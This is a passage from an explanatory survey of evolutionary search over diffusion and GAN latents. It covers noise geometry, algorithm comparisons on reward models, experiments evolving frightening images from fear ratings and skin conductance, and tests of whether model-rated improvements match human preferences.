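Starting noise also has a nearly constant length, which an evolutionary algorithm can easily change. Each of its d numbers zᵢ comes from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), so zᵢ² averages 1 and the squared length ‖z‖² = z₁² + … + z_d² averages d. The standard deviation of the squared length is √(2d), which is small compared with d when d is large, so the length stays close to √d. For 16,384 numbers, √d is 128, and the length typically deviates from this by only about 0.7. Almost every draw therefore has a length between 126 and 130, which places it on a thin shell around the origin.

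The distribution is densest at the origin, where every number is 0, but a random draw virtually never lands near it. Willis, Duckworth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sample-Efficient Optimisation over the Outputs of Generative Models* that diffusion models work reliably on noise that resembles a typical draw, and can produce poor images from other inputs, including high-density ones. Matching the Euclidean length of a typical draw, about 128, is not enough either, because a list of 16,384 ones has exactly that length and looks nothing like noise.

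Ordinary evolutionary operations affect the length in different ways:

- Averaging two independent draws gives a vector about 128/√2 ≈ 91 long, well inside the shell.
- Mutation with a standard deviation of 0.1 lengthens a vector from 128 to about 128.6. Fifteen such mutations in a row, without correction, would bring it to about 137.
- Crossover leaves the length about right, because every number in the child is still a draw from the same bell curve. This holds exactly for independent parents before selection.
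- Rotation changes the direction of the vector and leaves its length exactly the same.

Schweiger and colleagues let each number vary within a range of fixed width around its current value. The images became visibly noisy when the range was wider than about 1.6. When they changed only about 5% of the numbers at a time, they could widen the range to 6.4 and still get coherent images.

Willis and colleagues avoid the problem by building a small search space out of typical draws. They take K noise vectors as seeds and consider only mixtures z = w₁s₁ + … + w_Ks_K whose squared weights add up to 1. Such a mixture has the same statistics as a fresh draw, and the search has only K − 1 numbers to adjust. One prompt was for two astronauts playing badminton on the moon while drinking tea. Three seed images failed to match it and scored 1.31, 1.61 and 1.64 on ImageReward, a preference model whose scores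 mostly lie between −2 and 2. The best image in the two-dimensional space between them scored 1.96.

### Evolving the noise of diffusion models

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest comparison of evolutionary algorithms on starting noise, using two search spaces. In the first, the algorithm changes the noise directly. In the second, it keeps one noise vector and evolves a matrix that transforms it. A standard procedure, QR decomposition, extracts a rotation (possibly with a reflection) from each evolved matrix, so the transformed noise cannot leave the shell.

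They compared CoSyNE, a genetic algorithm, with SNES and PGPE, which sample from a normal distribution as CMA-ES does. They didn't test CMA-ES itself. At first they centred the distributions on the origin, and after a few updates the samples left the shell and the images deteriorated. They fixed this by centring each distribution on a random point of the shell and starting with a small spread.

Three of their four fitness measures were models: ImageReward, CLIP (which measures how well the image matches the prompt) and HPSv2 (an earlier version of HPSv3). The fourth was the image's JPEG file size, which they minimised. The main test used 200 prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 15 generations of 16 images for each prompt. For comparison, they ran random sampling, zero-order search and direct noise optimisation (DNO), which follows the gradient of the score. The table gives the best result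 for each prompt, averaged over the prompts.

| Search | ImageReward | CLIP | HPSv2 | JPEG size (kB, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1.41 | 37.1 | 0.301 | 66.9 |
| Zero-order | 1.46 | 37.6 | 0.304 | 53.3 |
| DNO (gradient) | 0.71 | 26.2 | 0.286 | 94.6 |
| CoSyNE, noise | 1.61 | 38.8 | 0.310 | 39.5 |
| CoSyNE, rotation | 1.53 | 38.4 | 0.307 | 38.7 |
| SNES, noise | 1.39 | 38.1 | 0.300 | 71.3 |
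| SNES, rotation | 1.34 | 37.4 | 0.300 | 57.8 |
| PGPE, noise | 1.26 | 37.1 | 0.299 | 88.3 |
| PGPE, rotation | 1.28 | 36.9 | 0.300 | 18.3 |

CoSyNE clearly did best on the three models. But Jajal and colleagues' general claim that evolutionary algorithms outperform the alternatives is too strong, because SNES and PGPE did no better than random sampling on ImageReward and HPSv2. Evolution improved the typical image more than the best one. The median ImageReward score in the population was 0.38 with random sampling and 1.38 with CoSyNE on noise. Evolution is therefore much more useful to someone who needs many good pictures than to someone who needs only one and could take the best of 240 random images with little loss.

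The gains also depended on the generator. On 60 prompts from a second collection, CoSyNE raised the best ImageReward score from 1.72 with random sampling to 1.82 for Stable Diffusion 3, but only from 1.67 to 1.69 for a fast version of PixArt-α. Jajal and colleagues suspect that some generators have noise spaces that are harder to search. They collected no new human ratings, so all of these gains are in M and may not be gains in H.

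Evolution used 55% to 76% less graphics memory than DNO and, for the same number of images, took 72% to 80% less time per step. DNO ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte card when refining 16 images at once. Evolution used up to 1.5 times as much memory as random and zero-order search and took 1.1 to 1.6 times as long.

The genetic algorithm, CoSyNE, raised scores quickly but lost diversity in doing so. Over a 50-generation run, the scores in its population varied widely at first and then became nearly equal, and the images for a given prompt came to look alike. Larger tournaments sped this up because a few high-scoring vectors became the parents of most of the next generation. Once the parents are nearly identical, crossover produces almost nothing new. SNES kept a moderate spread throughout, so Jajal and colleagues recommend strategies like it for longer runs. CoSyNE was still ahead after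 50 generations, however, so the advantage of SNES would have to appear later.

### Evolution and gradients

A gradient search works out how the score would respond to a tiny change in every number of z. *CARINOX* (2025) describes the calculation for starting noise. The program first finds how the score depends on the image, then passes this signal backwards through the generator to find how it depends on the noise. It then moves z a small distance in the direction of steepest increase:

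z′ = z + η∇R(z)

In the two-number example, the gradient at (0, 0) is (4, 2), which points at the best vector, and the search reaches it in one step with η = 0.5. Real scores are far less regular, but a single backward pass still gives a slope for each of the 16,384 numbers, whereas an evolutionary algorithm gets one score per image.

Given this advantage, the poor results for gradient methods are surprising. Schweiger and colleagues also found that one such method, OC-Flow, did poorly with Stable Diffusion 1.5. It averaged 0.42 on ImageReward, compared with 1.44 for the best of 400 random images, 1.56 for diagonal CMA-ES and 1.62 for their own evolution-like search. It also took 335 seconds per prompt, about 110 more than either diagonal CMA-ES or their own search.

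Much of the gap probably comes from how many starting points each method had. OC-Flow and DNO refined a single noise vector, and if that vector gave a bad composition, small steps often could not repair it. The other methods, including random sampling, could choose among many compositions. The budgets were also short, with DNO taking only 15 steps in the main comparison by Jajal and colleagues. They report that DNO needs more than 100 steps and concede that gradient methods will reach higher scores given enough time.

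The stronger argument for evolution is that it needs only scores. It doesn't need access to the weights of the generator or the rating model, and the score need not change smoothly. The score can be a file size, a person's answer or a rating from a general AI model. Ye and colleagues had such a model rate images out of 10 in the role of a photographer, artist, researcher or designer, and used its ratings as fitness. Searches using the researcher role removed background clutter, and those using the photographer role increased the contrast between light and shadow.

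The scores can also be approximate, because CMA-ES uses only their order, as Hansen notes. Doubling or cubing every score in the example would leave the run unchanged. Ye and colleagues used this to judge SDXL candidates from quick versions made in 4 denoising steps instead of 50, which cut the running time by about 85%. Their search still beat competing methods under the same conditions, because the quick versions mostly kept the candidates in the right order.

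The search tolerates scoring errors only up to a point. An algorithm that keeps only one image can retain it for a long time because of a lucky score, and Hansen warns that the step-size rule of CMA-ES works poorly when scores are very noisy. Averaging over several parents helps against random errors, which partly cancel, but not against consistent ones. If a rating model consistently overrates a texture, images with that texture will rank higher in every generation.

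### Is a weaker optimiser safer?

Evolution raises the score more slowly than a long gradient search, so it might stop before it reaches images that score well but look absurd. Ye and colleagues found some support for this when they ran DNO for 30 steps with PickScore as the target. In four examples, scores rose from 21.8–23.5 to 25.1–26.8, while unnatural fine patterns spread through the pictures until they lost coherence. This is overoptimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while human judgement of the images stalls or falls. Their own evolutionary search keeps the fine detail of the noise fixed, so it cannot produce such patterns by altering that detail. The images it evolved for one rating model also generally scored higher on four others than images from rival methods.

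This evidence is weak because most of the five rating models build on CLIP and may share its errors. Agreement from other models can't replace new human ratings. The evolved SDXL images also averaged only 24.0 on PickScore, below the final scores of all four DNO examples, so the comparison can't show whether evolved images would still look natural at a score of 26.

Gradient-free search also failed in some cases. Schweiger and colleagues show evolved images that have high ImageReward and HPSv2 scores but lack the central content of their prompts. PGPE was the weakest of the evolutionary algorithms on ImageReward, yet in the rotation space it produced by far the smallest JPEG files, often by making simple or single-coloured pictures that did not match the prompt. An optimiser that does poorly on a complicated score can still find an easy shortcut, and keeping the noise on the shell did not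 prevent this.

A slow optimiser does less damage than a fast one over the same number of images, but anyone can run it for longer. Restricting the search space helps however long the search runs, but only against errors that the rating model makes on the excluded images.

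## Can images be evolved to frighten people?

The searches that Jajal and colleagues compared raised rating models' scores, but nobody asked people whether the pictures had improved. In *Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience*, Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2024) at the University of Montreal evolved images to frighten the person looking at them, using that person's responses instead of a rating model. In one run the fitness was the fear the person reported, and in another it was a measure of their sweating.

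Valevicius and colleagues wanted a tool for studying conscious emotion. Neuroscientists have traditionally treated the amygdala, a small cluster of nuclei deep in the brain, as central to the experience of fear. Valevicius and colleagues think that such regions may only coordinate the body's response to a threat, while the feeling arises elsewhere. To study the two separately, researchers need pictures that reliably produce either the bodily response or the feeling. The group took its method from experiments that evolved images to excite single neurons in monkeys.

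### Three runs with different fitness

Twenty people looked at generated images and rated their fear on a continuous 10-point scale, while a sensor recorded their skin conductance. Each run had ten generations of eight images. After each generation, CMA-ES used the scores to produce eight new latent vectors. The runs differed only in the source of the scores:

- In the rating run, the fitness was the person's own fear rating.
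- In the skin conductance run, it was the person's skin conductance response.
- In the random run, it was a random number.

People rated the images in all three runs, even where their ratings did not influence the search. Ratings can change over 80 pictures for reasons unrelated to selection, because people tire, get used to the pictures or start to use the scale differently. The random run is important because these changes would appear there too.

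The rating run is a useful comparison for searches that rely on a rating model M. Its fitness was one person's judgement of the picture on the screen, so there were no model errors for the search to exploit. It gives an idea of how far a search can get with only 80 direct human judgements per run.

In the 2024 paper, the algorithm only chose new latent vectors for an existing generator. A later version of the study, with co-authors in Russia and Japan, appeared in the journal *Psychiatry and Clinical Neurosciences* in 2026. The press release, Skoltech's *Researchers developed a neural network-based approach for analyzing scary personal experiences* (2026), describes a model trained on the participants' data to generate scarier images, but the 2024 paper doesn't describe any such training.

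### Why 768 numbers were too many

The generator was Stable unCLIP, a diffusion model that can work from an image code instead of a text prompt. The code is a list of 768 numbers that CLIP produces to summarise a picture's content. Valevicius and colleagues first tried to evolve all 768 numbers, but the images never settled on a particular kind of subject.

A rough count suggests why. CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores, and eight images can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways. One ranking therefore carries at most log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Ten rankings carry at most 153 bits, or about a fifth of a bit for each of the 768 numbers. That is less than the one bit per number needed to decide whether each should go up or down, and noise in real ratings reduces the usable information further. CLIP codes also cover furniture, landscapes and everything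 else that people photograph, so many possible changes have little to do with fear.

The solution was to search a much smaller space. Valevicius and colleagues computed the codes of 2,700 animal pictures and applied principal components analysis. This finds the direction in which the codes vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. They kept the first 80 directions. In the standard form of the method, a candidate's code is

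e = ē + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₈₀v₈₀

where ē is the average code of the animal pictures and v₁ to v₈₀ are the directions. The search varies only the 80 weights a₁ to a₈₀, and the program converts the result back into a full CLIP code before generating the picture. The same 153 bits now amount to almost two per number. With this change, the images settled on a kind of animal within about six generations.

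This made the search feasible but ruled out images such as a dark corridor, a knife or a human face. The analysis also kept the directions in which animal pictures differ most, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most for fear. If some frightening feature varies little among ordinary animal pictures, the search may have had no way to exaggerate it.

### Fear ratings against skin conductance

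Over the last three generations, people rated the images in the rating run an average of 1.67 points higher than those in the random run and 1.72 points higher than those in the skin conductance run. Both differences were highly significant. The skin conductance and random runs differed by only 0.05 points (p = 0.94), and the other two figures imply that the skin conductance images were, if anything, less frightening than the random ones.

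The rating run and the skin conductance run both ended mostly on insects or insect-like animals, while the random run tended toward mammals. If the skin conductance signal had been only noise, that run should also have tended toward mammals, so the signal was apparently good enough to lead the search to a kind of animal that many people fear. Yet people found the skin conductance run's insects no more frightening than the random run's mammals.

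Valevicius and colleagues conclude that the images evolved with skin conductance lack some quality that would make them consciously frightening, but they don't identify it. "Insect-like" covers both ladybirds and cockroaches, and their map of the final images could hide such differences because it shows average positions for each kind of fitness.

The search may also have been making progress, but too slowly to raise fear within ten generations, because a skin conductance response can follow a cough or a stray thought and usually weakens as a person gets used to a series of pictures. If skin conductance rose during the run meant to raise it, the experiment increased sweating without increasing fear. Otherwise, the search failed at its own task, and we can learn little from the unchanged fear ratings about how sweating and fear are related. The 2024 paper reports only fear ratings as an outcome,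 so the move toward insects is the main sign that the search achieved anything.

### Were people really frightened?

In the rating run, the same ratings guided the search and measured its success. A picture rated too high by accident had too much influence on the next generation, but that generation consisted of new pictures with new ratings. Accidentally high ratings could therefore misdirect the search, but they couldn't by themselves make the average rise across generations.

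Participants' expectations are a more serious problem. People who repeatedly rate their fear can guess what the experiment is about. They may give an insect a high rating because insects are commonly feared, even if they feel little fear themselves. The search would then produce more insects, which would get high ratings for the same reason. In the Nightmare Machine, the faces with the most and the fewest "scary" votes made people almost equally anxious, which shows how poorly such labels can reflect feelings.

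If people had simply been marking insects high, the insects in the skin conductance run should also have received high marks, but they didn't. A more specific habit could still explain the result, such as giving high marks only to insects with visible fangs or many legs. The best check would be to have new people rate the final images from all three runs in mixed order, without knowing which run each came from. Measuring behaviour, such as how soon people look away, would also help.

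Even then, new raters might be less frightened than the original ones, because each rating run followed one person's fears rather than the average judgement H. For example, a picture that terrifies someone who fears moths may not frighten most other people.

The comparison of the last three generations also uses ratings from only 20 people, with 480 ratings for each kind of fitness. A difference of 1.67 points is large enough to be convincing as an average effect in this setting, but we can't tell from it how many of the 20 were strongly affected, or whether the method would work as well for people with other fears.

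*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, supports the finding that ratings can steer feelings, in this case toward pleasant ones. Ten people rated images from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant), and the system used their ratings to choose and generate further images. Over ten steps, the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60. A small learned model estimated from a person's ratings so far how rewarding another image would be, but the person kept rating the images, so the model's errors had less chance to accumulate. The main results include no run with random feedback, which makes the rise harder to interpret than the one in Montreal.

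### Signals that share the causes of fear

A large insect can make a person both sweat and feel afraid, so sweating and fear will often go together across a varied set of pictures. But sweating has other causes. *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures* cites earlier studies in which pleasant and unpleasant pictures both produced stronger bodily responses than neutral ones. Fear may also depend on things that add little to sweating, such as a sense that the animal could reach you.

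A toy model shows how this can mislead a search. Suppose that

sweating = threat + excitement
fear = threat + sense of danger

Picture A has a threat of 2 and an excitement of 5, while picture B has a threat of 4 and an excitement of 1. Both have a sense of danger of 1. Sweating, the sum of threat and excitement, is 7 for A and 5 for B, so a search based on sweating keeps A. Fear, the sum of threat and sense of danger, is 3 for A and 5 for B, so the search has kept the less frightening picture, even though sweating and fear share a cause and may well be correlated across ordinary pictures.

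Threat contributes to both signals, so the toy model would still predict some rise in fear over many generations. The Montreal experiment found none. Either the signal was too noisy for the search to make much progress, or the two signals are more weakly linked than in the toy model. The second explanation would fit the theory that the brain can detect a threat and prepare the body for it without the person feeling afraid.

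Combining several bodily signals might estimate fear better than using one. A 2015 master's thesis used a genetic algorithm to breed frightening images, with either the user's own fear rating or an estimate of fear from bodily signals as the fitness. The estimate came from a regression model fitted to brain waves and heart rates recorded while people watched clips from horror films, and it could detect different levels of fear. People rated the fifth generation of images as significantly more frightening than the first, and the high-scoring images differed from person to person.

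That overall result does not show how much the bodily estimate contributed. The regression was trained on film clips, in which movement and plot build fear over time, so it may work less well when someone glances at a still picture. Unlike a rating model, it also needs a person to look at every candidate image.

In a separate part of their study, Li and colleagues used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, to steer images toward a picture that people had memorised. People's ratings of the similarity rose over the run. This is evidence that EEG can help a search for a known picture, but the experiment on emotions did not use it. A further difficulty, which Li and colleagues point out, is that quite different images can evoke similar EEG responses. When two pictures produce the same signal, it cannot be used to select the one that produces the desired feeling.

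### Images evolved for a model of the amygdala

A model that predicts a brain response from an image removes the need for a viewer. In *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, Jang and Kragel (2025) built such models from existing brain scans of 20 people who had watched the film *500 Days of Summer*. They passed every fifth frame through EmoNet, a network trained to sort scenes into 20 emotional categories, and took 4,096 features from one of its later layers. For each viewer, they fitted a linear formula that used those features to predict activity at up to 252 points in the amygdala.

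They tested the formulas on parts of the recordings left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged about 0.05 in the amygdala and 0.22 in early visual areas. Both were clearly above chance, but 0.05 is very low for a model used as a fitness function. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since brain scans are noisy and the model didn't include the film's sound and story.

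Jang and Kragel also gave the models photographs that people in earlier studies had rated for arousal and pleasantness. The predicted amygdala response did not rise with arousal. It rose with pleasantness overall, but among the unpleasant pictures it was higher for the more unpleasant ones. A very pleasant picture could therefore score as high as a very unpleasant one, so maximising the predicted response to create a frightening image might produce a pleasant one instead.

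Jang and Kragel then used an evolutionary algorithm to search a generator's latent space for images that maximised the predicted response of the whole amygdala or of one of its parts. For three of the four parts, the models predicted a higher response to images evolved for that part than to other images. Nobody viewed the evolved images in a scanner or rated how they felt. The experiment therefore shows control over predicted amygdala activity, but did not test whether the images affect the amygdala itself or frighten anyone. They acknowledge that the film may have evoked little acute fear, which makes their models an especially uncertain guide to frightening images.

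### Treating phobias

The proposed medical use is graded exposure, which Pegler and colleagues also had in mind. Skoltech gives the example of someone afraid of spiders who starts with cartoons, moves on to photographs and videos, and finally learns to relax near a live spider. A generator could supply pictures for the early steps and tailor them to the patient. Unlike a fixed collection, a search can also keep producing new pictures.

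Human scoring is also less of a burden in exposure therapy than elsewhere, because patients already have to look at frightening pictures and rating each one takes little extra effort.

But a therapist needs pictures of a chosen intensity, and the Montreal search was designed only to make them as frightening as possible. To aim for a level t, the program could use −|r − t| as the fitness, where r is the patient's rating, so that a picture scores lower the further its rating is from t. Nobody has shown that this works with patients. The animal-only space would also be useless for someone afraid of heights or blood, although researchers could build other spaces in the same way.

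Some of the publicity claims far more than the evidence supports. The headline of REN TV's *Нейросетевая "Машина страха" избавит людей от фобий* (2026) means 'Neural-network "fear machine" will rid people of phobias', but the experiment measured how frightening people found pictures during a session, not whether anyone's phobia improved. REN TV also reports the more cautious view of Olga Valaeva, head of a centre for digital clinics at Moscow State University, who thinks more research is needed before widespread use. Gurgen Soghoyan, a co-author of the 2026 study, told Skoltech that the algorithm currently escalates fear using skin conductance and reported fear. In the same release, however, he says that images based on skin conductance were on average no more frightening than the reference images, so for now a therapist would do better to rely on what the patient reports.

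In a closely related proposal, *Generative AI-based closed-loop fMRI system* (2024), Kasahara, Oka, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues suggest connecting a brain scanner to an image generator. A decoder, a program trained to infer a person's mental state from brain activity, would estimate the person's fear, and the generator would produce a picture to strengthen it while the person tried to resist. The researchers warn that pushing fear to its maximum could cause intense distress, and that an inaccurate decoder could make the process unpredictable. They also worry about hostile uses, such as a search assistant that slips in images chosen to make its user angry or afraid.

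Kasahara and colleagues see a possible use in treating post-traumatic stress disorder, because existing treatments also present frightening stimuli repeatedly. But repetition in therapy gives fear time to subside, whereas an algorithm that maximises fear discards a picture once it stops being frightening.

 A therapist would have to control both the level of fear and the pace.

One way to spare patients the distress is to avoid showing them the feared thing. In earlier work that Kasahara and colleagues describe, people received a reward whenever activity in their visual brain areas resembled the pattern for a feared category. They weren't aware of the category, but their defensive responses to it weakened. The Montreal result is a reason for caution, because a weaker bodily response doesn't necessarily mean that a person feels less afraid.

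Valevicius and colleagues also plan to use brain decoders for research. They would evolve images using fear decoders for different brain regions, then ask people how frightening the images are. If images evolved with one region's decoder frightened people, that would be evidence that the region contributes to felt fear. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a decoder is a trained model and the search might only have exploited its errors. Fear decoders may be improving. In HKU Bulletin's *Mind over Matter* (2026), the psychologist Benjamin Becker describes new ones that read out consciously experienced fear as well as the intensity of emotion.

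## When the predicted rating rises, do people agree?

Testing whether the human rating H(G(z)) rises with the predicted rating M(G(z)) requires new ratings from people whose answers were not used to train the model or steer the search. Researchers usually show these people an evolved image beside an ordinary one from the same generator and ask which is better.

Suppose a program draws 300 random images and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. If the model ranked images exactly as people do, and people never disagreed, they would prefer the chosen image to another random one 300 times out of 301. If the model's ranking were unrelated to people's, the chosen image would win half the time, and if it were the reverse of people's, the chosen image would almost always lose. In published experiments, the share of wins has ranged from 0% to 84%.

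### A model of technical quality

The 84% came from a model of technical quality, which depends on faults such as blur, poor focus and wrong brightness. The ratings behind the model come from *KonIQ-10k* (Hosu, Lin and colleagues, 2019). Most earlier collections contained a few dozen clean photographs that researchers had damaged artificially. Hosu and colleagues instead picked 10,073 photographs with natural faults from almost ten million in a public archive, balancing them so that good and bad pictures of many subjects were well represented. They collected 1.2 million ratings from 1,459 crowd workers, about 120 per photograph.

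The network trained on these ratings, KonCept512, had a Spearman correlation of 0.921 with the average ratings of held-out photographs. According to Hosu and colleagues, this makes it about as accurate as nine human ratings of the same picture. On a separate set of mobile-camera photographs, the correlation was lower but still high, at 0.825. Both tests used photographs, so neither measured how well the network predicts ratings of drawings or paintings.

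*EvolGAN* (Roziere, Teytaud and colleagues, 2020) used KonCept512 as the fitness for a search over latent vectors. Its main generator was StyleGAN2, then the leading system for realistic faces, in versions trained on cats, horses, artworks and faces. With 300 candidates for each picture, people preferred the result to an ordinary image from the generator 83.7% of the time for cats, 70.4% for horses and 69.2% for artworks. For faces, with only 10 to 80 candidates, they preferred it 60.4% of the time.

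These comparisons were double-blind, and the cat result is far too strong to be chance. But only 11 people took part, and those with a strong photography background supplied 70% of the ratings. The reported margin of error for cats, 1.75 points, is too small because it assumes that all 446 ratings are independent. Photographers may also notice blur more readily than other people do, which would bring their choices closer to the model's predictions.

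Much of the gain probably came from avoiding failures. Among the generator's ordinary outputs, one cat had blood-like marks on its throat, one horse had merged with a human figure, and another picture had balls of hair floating in the air. Such pictures often look blurred or corrupted, so a model of technical quality can give them low scores without recognising the subject. This would also explain why the gain was smaller for faces, where StyleGAN2 seldom failed, although the shorter search may have contributed. A model that can reject the worst images in a batch may still be unable to tell a good image from a very good one, so an 84% preference over random cats does not show that a much longer search would keep improving the images.

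### How far each mutation moves

A setting called α determined how much of the latent vector could change at each step. For a vector of d numbers, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

r = max(1/d, min(1, αu))

It then goes through the vector and, with probability r, replaces each number with a fresh random draw. It keeps the new vector only if the new image scores higher. The value of α therefore decides what kind of search this is:

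- With α = 0, r is always 1/d. On average one number changes per step, so the image stays close to the original for as long as the search is short.
- With α = 1, r varies from step to step, and a mutation may change one number or nearly all of them.
- With α = ∞, r is 1. Every number changes, so each candidate is an unrelated random image.

The runs for cats, horses, artworks and faces all used α = ∞, so no candidate inherited anything from an earlier one. The program kept the best of up to 300 random images, which is not evolution in the usual sense. The high preference for cats is good evidence that KonCept512 can judge cat pictures, but it doesn't show whether evolution is a better way to search.

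Roziere and colleagues compared the settings on a generator of fashion photographs, using 40 or 320 candidates. People preferred the results to the starting images 74% of the time with α = 0, 58% with α = 1 and 61% with α = ∞, which is random search. Each figure is based on about 60 ratings, and the 13-point gap between α = 0 and random search is only about one and a half times its standard error. Their conclusion that evolutionary algorithms clearly outperformed random search is therefore too strong as a claim about what people preferred.

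They have better evidence on variety. They generated 50,000 fashion images with each setting and used a neural network to measure how much pairs of images differed. The average difference was 0.306 for the original generator, 0.303 with α = 0 and 0.283 with α = ∞, after 40 candidates per image. Small mutations also let a user improve a particular picture, whereas random search replaces it with another. But 320 small steps could still change the content, and in one example a dress became shorter.

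### Pokémon drawings

The setting mattered most for images the rating model was poorly equipped to judge. Roziere and colleagues used two versions of a smaller generator, one trained on 84 photographs of mountains and the other on 1,840 pictures of Pokémon. With α = 0 and 500 candidates, people preferred the evolved mountains 73% of the time. With α = ∞ and only 20 candidates, people preferred the originals to the Pokémon chosen by KonCept512 in all 24 comparisons, because the program had begun to pick dark, almost uniform images.

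This failure did not require a long search. Every candidate was an ordinary output of the generator, so the generator must have produced dark, empty pictures fairly often, and KonCept512 gave them the highest scores. They may have scored well because a plain dark picture has no edges that could look out of focus, though Roziere and colleagues did not test this. KonCept512 had been trained only on photographs, and it ranked these drawings in nearly the reverse of the order people would.

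Smaller mutations prevented the collapse but did not clearly improve the drawings. With α = 1/7, people preferred the evolved Pokémon 37% of the time after 500 candidates. With α = 0, they preferred it 55% of the time after 500 candidates, 52% after 2,000 and 56% after 6,000. The last figure has a standard error of 5 points, so it is compatible with no improvement.

The drawings survived partly because the search stayed near the original, but 6,000 changes to single numbers were enough to replace all 256 numbers in the vector many times over. The drawings may also have survived because the search optimised poorly and got stuck at a picture that no small change improved, before it could reach the dark ones.

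### Aesthetic quality

Roziere and colleagues repeated several tests, replacing KonCept512 with a model of aesthetic quality trained on AVA, the same contest photographs used to train NIMA. The improvement disappeared. People preferred the chosen images 47% of the time for cats, 56% for artworks, 43% for mountains, and 51% for faces even after 500 candidates.

Some of these samples were small. The margin of error for cats implies only about 50 ratings, but the 37-point gap between the two models is much too large to be due to chance. For artworks, the gap is 13 points, about twice its standard error, so the technical model's advantage is less certain.

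Roziere and colleagues suggest that people mostly agree about sharpness and brightness but often disagree about beauty, and that beauty may be harder for a network to predict. The choice of training photographs could matter too. Hosu and colleagues deliberately included pictures with serious faults, whereas AVA's pictures come from contests, where people enter work they are proud of. A model trained on AVA may therefore have seen few badly flawed pictures and learned little about giving them low ratings.

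Hall and Yaman knew of these disappointing results when they chose NIMA for their art experiment, but they assumed that good art needs more than technical quality. They tested NIMA's local search, the 100-step mutation, separately from full evolution by applying it to 20 random pictures. The 31 new raters compared each picture before and after the search and preferred the later version 51% of the time.

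Individual pictures differed widely from that average in both directions. One picture's new version won 77% of its comparisons, and another's won only 10%. The search was clearly changing things that people cared about, but a higher score did not indicate whether they liked the changes. Raters seemed to like sharper contours and stronger colours more than changes to the composition or the choice of colours.

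In the full evolution, NIMA's average score rose quickly and then levelled off. Most of the highest-scoring pictures were blurry, with diffuse outlines and sometimes a hint of sky. Photographers often blur a background on purpose, so NIMA's training may have taught it not to penalise large soft areas, but this is a guess. Raters preferred these pictures 49% of the time overall, but they clearly favoured the evolved picture in only two of the ten pairs and leaned toward the random one in most.

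The pictures evolved with five people's ratings were sharper and more varied, and people preferred them in 185 of 310 comparisons (60%). Hall and Yaman report that chance alone would produce a result this strong less than once in a thousand times. Their test treats all 310 choices as independent, although there were only ten pairs of pictures. The evolved picture won in eight of the ten pairs, and chance alone would produce eight or more wins about 5% of the time. The advantage is probably real, but we can be less sure that it would appear with other pictures.

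The improvement in the run with human ratings probably came mostly from people's choices between pictures. That run also used NIMA for its mutations, but the 51% result shows that those mutations did not improve pictures on average. The 60% result also shows that taste in these pictures was not purely individual, since five people's average ratings helped to find images that 31 others tended to like. Disagreement about beauty therefore cannot fully explain why the aesthetic models failed.

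Even the human-guided run seems not to have progressed very far. Whenever two pictures in a generation were too similar, the program replaced one with a new random picture that had gone through the same local search. This happened 17 times. The five raters scored 14 of the newcomers above the generation's average, and the newcomers' average advantage was 0.67 points. Hall and Yaman think, plausibly, that people were rewarding novelty, but even if they were, newcomers with no evolved ancestors should usually have scored below a population that evolution had greatly improved. The average rating was still rising at generation 25, so a longer run might have produced a clearer difference.

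### A beauty filter without new raters

Researchers with an accurate rating model may be tempted to skip the human test. Nguyen and Htin (2025), in *Regression Guided Strategy to Automated Facial Beauty Optimization through Image Synthesis*, built a beauty filter that edits photographs of faces. Ordinary filters apply fixed rules, such as smoothing skin or enlarging eyes. Nguyen and Htin wanted theirs to learn from ratings what makes a face attractive and choose its own edits.

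The rating model was trained on SCUT-FBP5500, a collection of 5,500 Asian and Caucasian faces that 60 volunteers rated from 1 to 5. Two face-recognition networks each turn a picture into 512 features, and a small network converts the combined features into a score. On held-out faces, the predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.931 with the average human ratings and a mean absolute error of 0.19 points.

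To edit a photograph, the program first finds a latent vector from which StyleGAN2 can reproduce the face as closely as possible. CMA-ES then starts from that vector with a small step size of 0.06 and runs for a few hundred iterations. Nguyen and Htin chose it because the beauty scores were noisy, which had hindered gradient methods. The search minimises

L = β₁ · max(D, θ) + β₂ · (5 − M)²

Here D measures how different the new image looks from the original photograph, according to a network trained on image recognition, and M is the predicted beauty. The weights β₁ and β₂ set the balance between keeping the face recognisable and raising its predicted beauty. Differences smaller than θ add no extra penalty, but once D exceeds θ, a further change is worthwhile only if the gain in predicted beauty outweighs the added penalty.

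The squared term also gives less reward for the same improvement in beauty as the score rises. Going from 3 to 3.5 lowers (5 − M)² by 1.75, while going from 4 to 4.5 lowers it by only 0.75. The target of 5 is still extreme, since a face could average 5 only if all 60 volunteers gave it the top mark.

In almost all of the edited pictures, the skin became clearer, with fewer wrinkles and blemishes. Hair often looked neater, straighter or smoother. Some faces got a slightly more defined chin and jawline, eyebrows with a different tilt or position, or lips of a different thickness, shape or colour. Several of these changes usually happened together, which Nguyen and Htin take as support for the view that people judge a face as a whole.

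The paper describes the improvements as visually noticeable, but no new raters judged whether the edited faces were more attractive. The correlation of 0.931 does not show whether they were, because it comes from photographs of real people and the edited faces are synthetic. Many people would probably prefer the clearer skin, but their response to an altered jaw or mouth is harder to guess, particularly on someone they know. Nobody tested whether friends would still recognise the person, which D can only estimate.

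A fair test would compare the edited face with StyleGAN2's unedited reconstruction of the same photograph. Reconstruction can remove fine detail, including blemishes, so raters comparing the edited face with the photograph itself might prefer it for smoothing that the beauty search didn't cause. The new raters should also come from several countries. Nguyen and Htin note that most of the volunteers who rated the training images were East Asian, and that the model may therefore favour fairer skin and neater hair.

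### Evolution in newer image and video generators

More recent work has applied evolution to much larger generators. He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, introduced EvoSearch, which evolves the starting noise of a diffusion model and then goes on to evolve partly denoised versions of the picture. A mutated noise vector is

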